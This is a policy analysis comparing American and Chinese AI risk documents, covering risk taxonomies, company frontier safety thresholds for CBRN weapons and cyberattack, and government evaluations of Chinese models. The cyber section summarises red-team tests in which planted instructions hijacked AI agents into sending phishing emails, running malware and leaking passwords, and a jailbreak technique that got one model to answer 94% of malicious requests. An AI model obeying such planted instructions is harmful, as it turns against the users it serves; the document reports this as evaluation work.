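Siddiqui and colleagues build on the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024). Zeng's team read eight government documents and 16 policies from nine companies line by line, deliberately without using language models. They extracted 314 risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Their counts for governments use the 45 categories.

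| Jurisdiction | Documents read | Categories covered, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 | 23 |
| United States | 1 (Executive Order 14110) | 20 in a caption, 16 in the text |
| China | 5 | 23 |

These totals are weak evidence of which government worries most. The researchers compared one American order with five Chinese regulations, and China's 2023 interim measures alone account for 20 categories. Only seven of the 23 European categories come with mandatory requirements under the AI Act, because the researchers also counted risks from the non-binding explanatory passages. The count of 314 specific risks is no better a measure, because the researchers produced 132 of them by crossing lists, for example by pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data.

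The text puts the number of categories shared by all three jurisdictions at seven but names ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations, discrimination and unfair market practices. The ten do not include weapons, cyberattack or persuasion. The closest to autonomy is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which concerns putting AI in charge of a system without human supervision, a more ordinary concern than a model copying itself.

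This finding does not contradict the strong overlap on CBRN that Siddiqui and colleagues found a year later, because the two teams coded different material.

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues required a category to appear in all three jurisdictions and focused on documents with some binding restrictions. They left out developers' frontier safety frameworks because they wanted risks that companies legally prohibit. The taxonomy therefore mostly compares lists of forbidden uses and content, and cannot show how American developers think about capability thresholds.

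The text's list of areas that the executive order covers omits security risks, the taxonomy's category for malware and attacks on other systems. This is a coding problem, because the order gave automated cyberattack as one of its three examples of a dangerous capability. Security may be one of the four categories counted in the caption's total but not in the text's.

The taxonomy is more informative about what is unique to each country. "Disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, appeared only in Chinese regulations and in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu. Harm to workers through displacement or surveillance appeared only in the American order, and no company's policy covered it. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the categories in China's interim measures. Chinese corporate documents may therefore largely repeat what the regulator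 requires. This is a reason not to treat the 13 that Siddiqui and colleagues coded as independent evidence of what Chinese companies fear.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, turned the taxonomy into a test of 5,694 prompts and measured how often 22 models refused them. Refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%. The automated grader agreed well with human annotators (kappa of 0.86), but the test measures refusal and, like China's question banks, does not measure uplift.

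### Larger counts since 2025

Later projects code far more documents, mostly by machine. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 texts from AGORA. Six documents is a small trial for a set of that size. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which displays the results, warns that AGORA consists mainly of American documents, most of them federal.

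*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used these classifications for 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counted how many mention each of 24 risks, and how many of those set out governance measures in detail.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Detailed measures, as a share of mentions |
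|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |

The fourth row shows that federal documents as a whole seldom discuss AI that pursues its own goals, which complicates the 2024 picture of autonomy as an American concern. The emphasis that Siddiqui and colleagues found probably comes from a few prominent texts. The count is itself distorted because it includes bills that never passed and gives a minor funding bill the same weight as an executive order. The categories also don't match the four dangers, since weapons and cyberattack share a row, and influence shares one with surveillance. To compare these figures with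 China's, someone would have to code a set of Chinese documents in the same way.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) covers China, the United States, the European Union and the engineering body IEEE. It counts mentions of topics such as social governance (52 in the Chinese sources) and economic impact (36). These categories are too broad to show anything about weapons or loss of control.

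*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. xAI's framework gets half marks for its coverage of known risks because it covers CBRN, cyberattack and loss of control but omits persuasion and automated AI research. Neglect of persuasion is therefore not limited to China.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. None of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published a full safety framework. Their grades for safety frameworks were D-, D- and F, compared with B- for Anthropic and C+ for OpenAI. Some Western companies also received low grades, with a D for xAI and an F for the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and the grades reflect the reviewers'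 judgement, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a framework.

### The 2024 findings as claims to test

Put in a form that newer documents can confirm or overturn, the results of Siddiqui and colleagues amount to five claims.

1. **Both countries' documents treat CBRN weapons as a danger of advanced AI.** One side would have to drop the subject to overturn this. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework pointed the other way, with the fuller treatment that Carnegie Endowment researchers noted.
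2. **The two sides share only part of their concern about cyberattack.** The claim fails if current Chinese texts describe AI as an attacker's tool, or as an attacker itself, as fully as American ones do.
3. **Chinese documents seldom treat persuasion as a dangerous capability.** A Chinese standard that set a limit on persuasive ability would overturn this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, already assess persuasion at Shanghai AI Laboratory, though theirs is a research report and binds nobody. The gap could also close from the American side, if developers stop tracking persuasion.
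4. **Chinese companies acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them.** The missing frameworks at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fit this claim as of mid-2026. Published thresholds and test results from several large Chinese developers would count against it.
5. **Chinese documents mention autonomy far less often than American ones.** Only a fresh count on both sides can settle this, and the coders would have to search widely, because TC260's framework spreads the subject over several classes of risk.

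## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2024 that American and Chinese documents agreed more closely on weapons of mass destruction than on any other dangerous capability. Both countries' documents still cover these weapons, but they list different ones. Within this category, OpenAI and Anthropic now set thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons. TC260's first two frameworks included missiles, which American texts leave out, and did not mention radiological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also specify whom a model would have to help, and with what, to reach a threshold, while TC260 described the danger without setting one.

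### American definitions and thresholds

In AI 600-1, published in July 2024, NIST describes the risk as easier access to "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. This covers both a chatbot that gathers scattered facts for someone with no scientific training and software that proposes a new toxic molecule. NIST cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, and notes that making a weapon also takes expertise, materials and equipment. The models in that research were far weaker than those of late 2026.

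The Trump administration's AI Action Plan keeps the concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and adds explosive weapons. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for such risks. Its main biosecurity measures apply to the supply of genetic material. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rule rather than relying on voluntary declarations, and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Someone with a harmful design still has to obtain the physical material, so a supplier can refuse the order whether the design came from a chatbot or a journal. The rule would not apply to laboratories without federal funding.

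California's SB 53 sets its standard by the quality of the help a model gives, without specifying how skilled the recipient must be. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives meaningful help that enables novices (people with a basic technical background) to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI compares the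 model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

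OpenAI's Critical level and CB-2 both concern help beyond the novice level, but a model could reach one without reaching the other. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen without human involvement would reach Critical, but it would reach CB-2 only if the result could be far worse than COVID-19.

Google DeepMind still includes all four kinds of weapon. The third edition of its Frontier Safety Framework has a single CBRN level, which a model reaches if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company judges this against reference scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how an attack might happen. The framework has no separate level for new weapons, so a model that helped only a well-funded expert team might not reach the CBRN level.

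### Novices, experts and the turn to biology

The reason for separate thresholds is easier to see if the added harm is written as a product:

*added harm = number of people who would try × rise in their success rate × harm from each success*

A trial with novices cannot rule out the danger from experts, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt an attack with a known agent, a model raises their success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and each success kills 1,000 people. The model adds 1,000 expected deaths. It adds the same number if ten expert teams would try to build something new, the model raises their success rate by one percentage point, and each success kills 10,000. The two groups also require different safeguards, because a filter that blocks basic instructions may stop a novice but miss an expert who asks a narrow technical question that looks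 like ordinary research.

Real cases already involve both groups. The Straits Times's *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* reports that a chatbot told the biosecurity expert David Relman how to make a pathogen drug-resistant and use it on public transport. The chatbot's developer later added safeguards. The article also covers a September 2026 Anthropic report that researchers had used Claude to try to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and to adapt bird flu to mammals. Some had tried to hide their purpose. People who can attempt such experiments have more expertise than the novices CB-1 describes.

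Neither case shows that a model has enabled anyone to make a weapon. The Straits Times cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that turning a model's advice into a working biological weapon still required specialised expertise and laboratory skill. The finding predates the models of 2026, but it shows that an evaluation would have to measure whether a model's advice helps people do the laboratory work.

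Developers have several reasons to concentrate on biology and chemistry. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and a model cannot supply. Radioactive sources are easier to obtain, but a device scattering them would normally kill far fewer people than a successful pandemic agent. A pathogen can multiply and spread after release, and much of the relevant science is public, so missing knowledge may be a larger obstacle for an attacker. Toxic chemicals do not multiply, but many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses.

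Nuclear capabilities are also hard for a private company to test because much of the information needed to check a model's answers is classified. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, meaning it studies the danger but has set no threshold. Even without a threshold, the companies' usage policies forbid seeking help with nuclear weapons.

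Chinese researchers have narrowed the subject in the same way. In July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory first published test results under its joint framework with Concordia AI, it assessed biological and chemical risks together. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line, though it said stronger conclusions would need more detailed study.

### The Chinese texts from 2024 to 2026

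The February 2024 document TC260-003 included a warning about biological and chemical weapons, but TC260 dropped it when it turned the document into a national standard. AI Safety in China reports that the final 2025 standards, like the 2024 drafts, focused on current harms instead of emerging frontier risks. TC260 may have removed the warning because it came with no test, so providers had no clear way to show regulators that they had complied.

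The subject reappeared within months in version 1.0 of the non-binding framework, dated September 2024. In it, TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use weapons of mass destruction. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same four verbs, also about non-experts, less than a year earlier. The next phrase, on cyberattacks through the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, also resembles the order. TC260's drafters almost certainly worked from the American text, so this agreement is partly borrowed and should not count as two groups of experts independently reaching the same view. However, AI Safety in China noted at the time that the framework's technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at such risks.

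TC260 rewrote the entry a year later, in version 2.0, under the heading "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of the weapons. "Loss of control" here means dangerous knowledge spreading beyond the controls that states place on it, not an AI system escaping its operators. As Sheehan and Singer explain, TC260 acknowledged that training data for modern models inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It also warned that extremists and terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers.

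Version 2.0 also recommended that developers exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This could help with open-weight models, because users can train away a refusal more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had. But it addresses only part of the danger TC260 described, since a model that can search outside documents may find what its developer left out. Developers would also struggle to decide what to exclude, because the biology needed to make a vaccine overlaps with that needed to alter a virus.

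The central government said less than TC260 had two months earlier. In an arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" and mentioned a workshop on the subject that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AI Safety in China found that the sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not discuss dangers from AI, although the white paper elsewhere called for reducing AI's proliferation risks in general.

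According to the newsletter, this was apparently the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the link between AI and dual-use chemicals. The omission of biology is weaker evidence. Chinese government bodies had mentioned AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, and the government may have wanted to use the white paper to publicise the workshop. A diplomatic text tends to feature what a government has done, whereas TC260 was compiling a list of dangers.

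CAICT's 58-page report on AI safety, published three days before the white paper, did not discuss CBRN. AI Safety in China called this surprising because the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed the importance of these risks. In September 2024, CAICT and Alibaba Cloud had raised concerns about language models in the chemical and nuclear industries, though industrial use is a different issue from building weapons. CAICT published detailed test results on coding models alongside the 2025 report, so it may have written most about the dangers for which it had data. Its January 2026 report covered hazardous chemicals, but as a content security topic.

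A third text from November 2025 covered more than either of these. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of misuse in CBRN and missile domains and proposed joint international restrictions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. Of the three Chinese texts from that month, one linked AI only to chemicals, one omitted CBRN weapons, and this one covered all of them. Any conclusion about "China's view" would therefore depend largely on which text was used.

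Chinese scholars have discussed biology in more detail than the white paper did. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argued in an academic essay that AI can make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct, particularly when someone has fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards. She noted that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance, and that great-power rivalry makes cooperation harder. She also argued that AI could improve early warning of outbreaks and emergency decisions. Xiao wanted cooperation to run through the United Nations, partly because developing countries struggle to access important biological databases. An American biosecurity policy built around domestic DNA suppliers would do little for those countries.

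Tsinghua University scholars have focused on who might carry out an attack. In March 2026, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, including a chapter on terrorists' use of highly capable language models. The collection followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Version 2.0 of the framework also focuses on terrorists and criminal groups. Anthropic's CB-2 instead describes attackers by their resources and expertise, so it could also cover a team working for a government.

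AI Safety in China reported on 10 September 2026 that the regulator, the CAC, had flagged risks from combining AI and biology, along with loss of control. The CAC runs the filing system, so its attention matters more for future rules than an academic essay does, but flagging these risks does not create a test for them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* had found after the World AI Conference in July that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and less on catastrophic misuse.

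TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework four days after the newsletter's report. The preface emphasizes automated cyberattacks, the spread of online dangers into the physical world, and AI that improves itself, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The framework's governing principles call for research into common norms for catastrophic AI risks and for timely action against threats to human survival. These principles are broad enough to cover a biological weapon, but they don't specify how much help a model could give someone building one before its developer must act.

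Draft export controls from October 2026 also address cyberattack more explicitly than biological or chemical weapons. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes four kinds of AI technology that the draft would ban from export. One is systems with powerful cyber capabilities, such as generating and running malicious code. None of the four is defined by an ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, although the ban on exporting models trained on "core data", whose disclosure could gravely threaten the country, might cover a model trained on secret weapons research.

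### Missiles in place of radiological weapons

The Chinese phrase in versions 1.0 and 2.0 is *he sheng hua dao* (核生化导), whose four characters stand for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile. The official English translation of version 2.0 also says "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". English-language commentary tends to obscure the difference from "CBRN", which has "radiological" in place of "missile". Sheehan and Singer, for example, quote the translation accurately but use "CBRN" in their own description of the risk. Both versions are now superseded, so the missile wording needs to be checked against the application risks in version 3.0 before it is presented as current policy.

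| Text | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other dangerous materials |
| AI Action Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explosives |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Threshold | Threshold | Research only | Research only | – |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold | No threshold | – |
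| Google DeepMind, third edition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| TC260, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Missiles |
| World Internet Conference report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missiles |

TC260 probably took its list from export control. Chinese law on dual-use goods applies particularly to items that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or their delivery vehicles, and the entry in version 1.0 appears under a heading about dual-use items and technologies. Missiles belong on such a list because they carry the other three kinds of weapon. The American term comes from military protection and emergency response, where responders must prepare for radiological contamination.

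Read literally, the lists would produce different tests. An evaluator using the Chinese wording would ask a model about rocket engines and guidance systems, even for a missile with a conventional warhead, while one using the American wording would ask about a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. But the Chinese word for "nuclear" can loosely cover radioactive hazards, so TC260 may not have meant to exclude dirty bombs. Some American thresholds also include delivery of the weapons they cover. Anthropic's, for example, refer to deploying a chemical or biological weapon as well as obtaining it.

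The difference matters little for a shared test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, because every list includes biology. It would matter more if the two governments agreed to restrict AI assistance with "weapons of mass destruction" and then had to define the phrase. Building a long-range missile takes a large engineering programme, so including missiles would shift attention from lone terrorists towards states.

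### A biological design tool

Most of these texts are written for systems that answer questions in words. A biological design tool may instead take a description of a protein and return a sequence of amino acids, or take part of a genome and continue it. Such a tool may be unable to give laboratory instructions, such as how to grow a virus, so it offers little to a novice, but a skilled biologist could use it to find a design that nobody has published.

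Evo 2, an open genome model that the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, shows how such tools can fall outside the rules. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twenty times the reporting threshold of 10²³ that Biden's executive order had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Trump had revoked the order a month before the release. The threshold in California's SB 53 is fifty times the computation used to train Evo 2, and the law applies only to models designed for a broad range of tasks. The EU code does not cover Evo 2 because the European Commission's guidelines reserve the term "general-purpose" mainly for models that can generate language, images or video.

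NIST's voluntary guidance, AI 600-1, covers biological and chemical design tools and warns that they may extend design abilities beyond what a text-based model can provide. The Action Plan's DNA screening could stop an order for a dangerous design, but a design tool may also weaken this check. Screening software largely compares orders with known dangerous sequences, and a tool could propose an unfamiliar sequence that does the same thing.

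Company thresholds could apply to such a tool even if it cannot chat, because they concern what it enables. OpenAI's Critical level would also cover a general model that operated a design tool and laboratory equipment by itself. The Straits Times describes specialised products from the same companies, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome for studying DNA. But a company's framework does not bind a university or institute that releases its own model, and most companies decide for themselves which products need a full assessment.

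China's 2023 interim measures do not cover a design tool used inside a laboratory. A question bank on socialist values would not meaningfully test a model that outputs DNA. TC260's framework covers AI in general, so it can include such a tool, but it is not binding. Version 2.0 of the framework also raised ethical risks in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain. Its weapons entry fits a chatbot better than a design tool, because it describes people acquiring knowledge from training data and retrieved documents.

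The countermeasure in version 2.0, however, suits a design tool well. Evo 2's developers had already done something similar by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This makes the model less capable with those viruses, but because its parameters are open, a user could try to restore the ability by training it on public genetic data.

Some researchers in China are developing tests and safeguards for this kind of model. A team supervised by Zhang Qiang of Zhejiang University built SciSafeEval, a benchmark of 31,840 questions that covers molecular, protein and genomic "languages" as well as ordinary text. Its subjects include toxic compounds, viruses and nuclear physics. AI Safety in China also reports Chinese research on safer protein models. Such research could give TC260 a way to test design tools, which it cannot do with its question banks for chatbots.

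## Cyberattack

A model with access to a computer network can carry out a cyberattack by itself, whereas someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs a laboratory. It is hard to say when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, because people who defend software look for the same flaws as people who attack it. The documents add to the difficulty by discussing several dangers under the single heading of security. A model can be the attacker's tool, or attack on its own. It can also be the target, when someone tricks it into misbehaving or steals its weights (its parameters). And a government can regard a model as a threat because a rival country made it.

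NIST's AI 600-1 has a single entry on information security that covers both AI that makes hacking easier and attacks on a model's own data, code and weights. California's SB 53 separates them. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident meets the harm threshold that the statute sets for weapons. That clause does not seem to cover a criminal who directs the attack and uses a model as an assistant, although the statute does cover a model's expert help with a nerve agent. A separate provision on theft requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

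### Thresholds in American company policies

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattack. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It could do so by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

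The other companies treat cyber capabilities differently. The third edition of Google DeepMind's framework has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's February 2025 framework described outcomes, such as a model breaking by itself into the network of a company that follows best security practice. The second version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it.

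Any such level depends on who the attacker is. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources they assume an attack requires, and to specify the attackers. These range from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced teams that states often back. As with weapons, a trial with novices would reveal little about how much a model helps such a team.

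On 1 September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, the highest cyber threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contained no finished set of safeguards for that level and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some, which helps explain why OpenAI had started rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

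### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The American government's most detailed public evidence on AI and hacking is about Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate these models, and NIST published the first report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.

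CAISI also tested the models as targets, giving AI agents ordinary tasks and planting malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

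Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented all this as a contest between American and "adversary AI", and said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Only some of the results support that conclusion. A model that is easy to hijack puts its users at risk, and one that rarely refuses is more useful to criminals. But a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous as a weapon, so DeepSeek's weaker performance on cyber tasks should have counted in its favour in that respect.

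**CAISI's published cyber results for Chinese models**

| Date | Model | Cyber result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind on cyber tasks | Best American model solved over 20% more |
| Dec 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% on CVE-Bench, 40.0% on Cybench | GPT-5: 65.6% and 73.5% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% on hard security puzzles | GPT-5.5: 71% |
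| 8 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 was four months older |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (joint test with Britain) | Step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, on average | Best American models: step 28.5 |

The later reports are narrower and more technical. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cyber tasks. Kimi scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek on one of two benchmarks but no higher on the other, where it also trailed OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

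For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI's estimate covers five subjects, of which cyber is one, and rests on a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

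CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten. CAISI estimated the 32% in the table from a subset of the puzzles.

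Chinese models' lag behind the frontier has shrunk fastest in cyber. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in cyber. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* independently reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

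*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of what such a model can do. The evaluators gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The evaluators therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks when someone told it to and gave it initial access. On a separate benchmark, K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 flaws tested, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20.

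UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards were on but never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal would be choosing between K3 as released and an American model that may refuse. The gap in maximum ability therefore probably overstates the American models' advantage for members of the public who want to carry out cyberattacks.

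In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The exact scope of the ban is unclear, but both reports appeared in July, and results on Chinese models continued to reach the public.

### Malware, coding models and Framework 3.0

Chinese regulators mentioned AI-written malware as early as February 2024, in TC260-003. TC260 dropped that warning from the later national standard, along with the one about biological and chemical weapons. The requirements that remained binding in practice mostly concern attacks on the model itself. TC260-003 tells providers to keep training systems separate from those that serve the public, to watch for malicious inputs, and to check their software for known weaknesses.

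CAICT also discusses attacks on AI systems in its January 2026 report. It describes AI as "easy to attack and hard to defend", largely meaning that AI systems themselves are easy to attack, since anyone who can write a sentence can try to get around a model's safeguards. One of its examples is a popular program for running DeepSeek's models on one's own computers. By default, the program let outsiders connect without a password. But CAICT also warns that open-source release makes it easier for people to use a model in attacks.

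The institute had better evidence for that warning than most. Its November 2025 tests covered 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and it rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Non-experts who described what they wanted in words obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. AI Safety in China reports that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. If both percentages refer to the same attempts, someone would still have had to adapt about seven in ten of the working programs before they could do real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests disguised with advanced methods. They resisted 53.7% of the time when testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite.

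These results are harsher on China's best-known developers than one might expect from a Chinese state institute. They also suggest that Chinese evaluators care about more than political content, at least in this field. But like CAISI's benchmark scores, they measure what a model produces, and writing a harmful program is only one stage of breaking into a defended network. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions tested the later stages with a benchmark called PACEbench. Seven frontier models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse in networks of several machines, and none got past real defensive software. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat. Kimi K3's success in the simulated network has since made part of that conclusion out of date, but the finding about defences still applies because the simulation had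 none.

Official texts were slower to take up the subject. The cyber section of the State Council's arms control white paper, published three days after CAICT's results, did not mention AI. By September 2026, the subject was in the preface to TC260's Framework 3.0, which describes automated, large-scale attacks as changing the balance between offence and defence. The framework also has entries on AI as an attacker's tool and on agents that attack unprompted. Together, these passages describe the danger as fully as any American government text does, so the 2024 finding that the two countries shared only part of this concern no longer holds. TC260 still does not specify a level of ability at which a developer must act.

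Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set levels for cyber offence in their voluntary framework. In the laboratory's first published round of tests, in July 2025, no model crossed the yellow line, but the models tested were a year older than Kimi K3.

### The state security minister's article

The day before Framework 3.0 came out, the CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes his claim that some countries and organisations can now quickly find large numbers of flaws, automatically link them into a route of attack, and complete complex intrusions. Chen said this drastically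 lowered the skill and cost required for an attack and put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk.

Much of that could have come from an American safety framework. The EU code also uses the phrase "lowering the barriers". Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, without a matching rise in attacks. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he left out China's own use of AI in hacking.

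Elsewhere in the article, Chen lists six major risks, beginning with the threat to political, institutional and ideological security. He also complains of American technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems". According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen views AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and rivalry with foreign powers. In Cowhig's (2026) translation in *2026*, Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers and treats security as the baseline for developing it. A minister of state security can be expected to write about foreign threats, so the article is better evidence of how his ministry sees AI than of how China's technical regulators do.

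Other Chinese writers were less pessimistic about Mythos. China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, reported in April that people in the field were calling Mythos a security model of "nuclear weapon" class, but the newspaper saw an opportunity for Chinese security companies as well as pressure on them. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, worried about the power such models give a few technology companies, which he thought might intensify competition between states. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research body with close ties to Chen's ministry.

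Chen and Lutnick both treat the other country's models as a threat. Lutnick warned Americans against using Chinese models because they were weak and easy to subvert, while Chen worried about American models because they were strong and somebody else might use them against Chinese systems.

### When the same skill serves attackers and defenders

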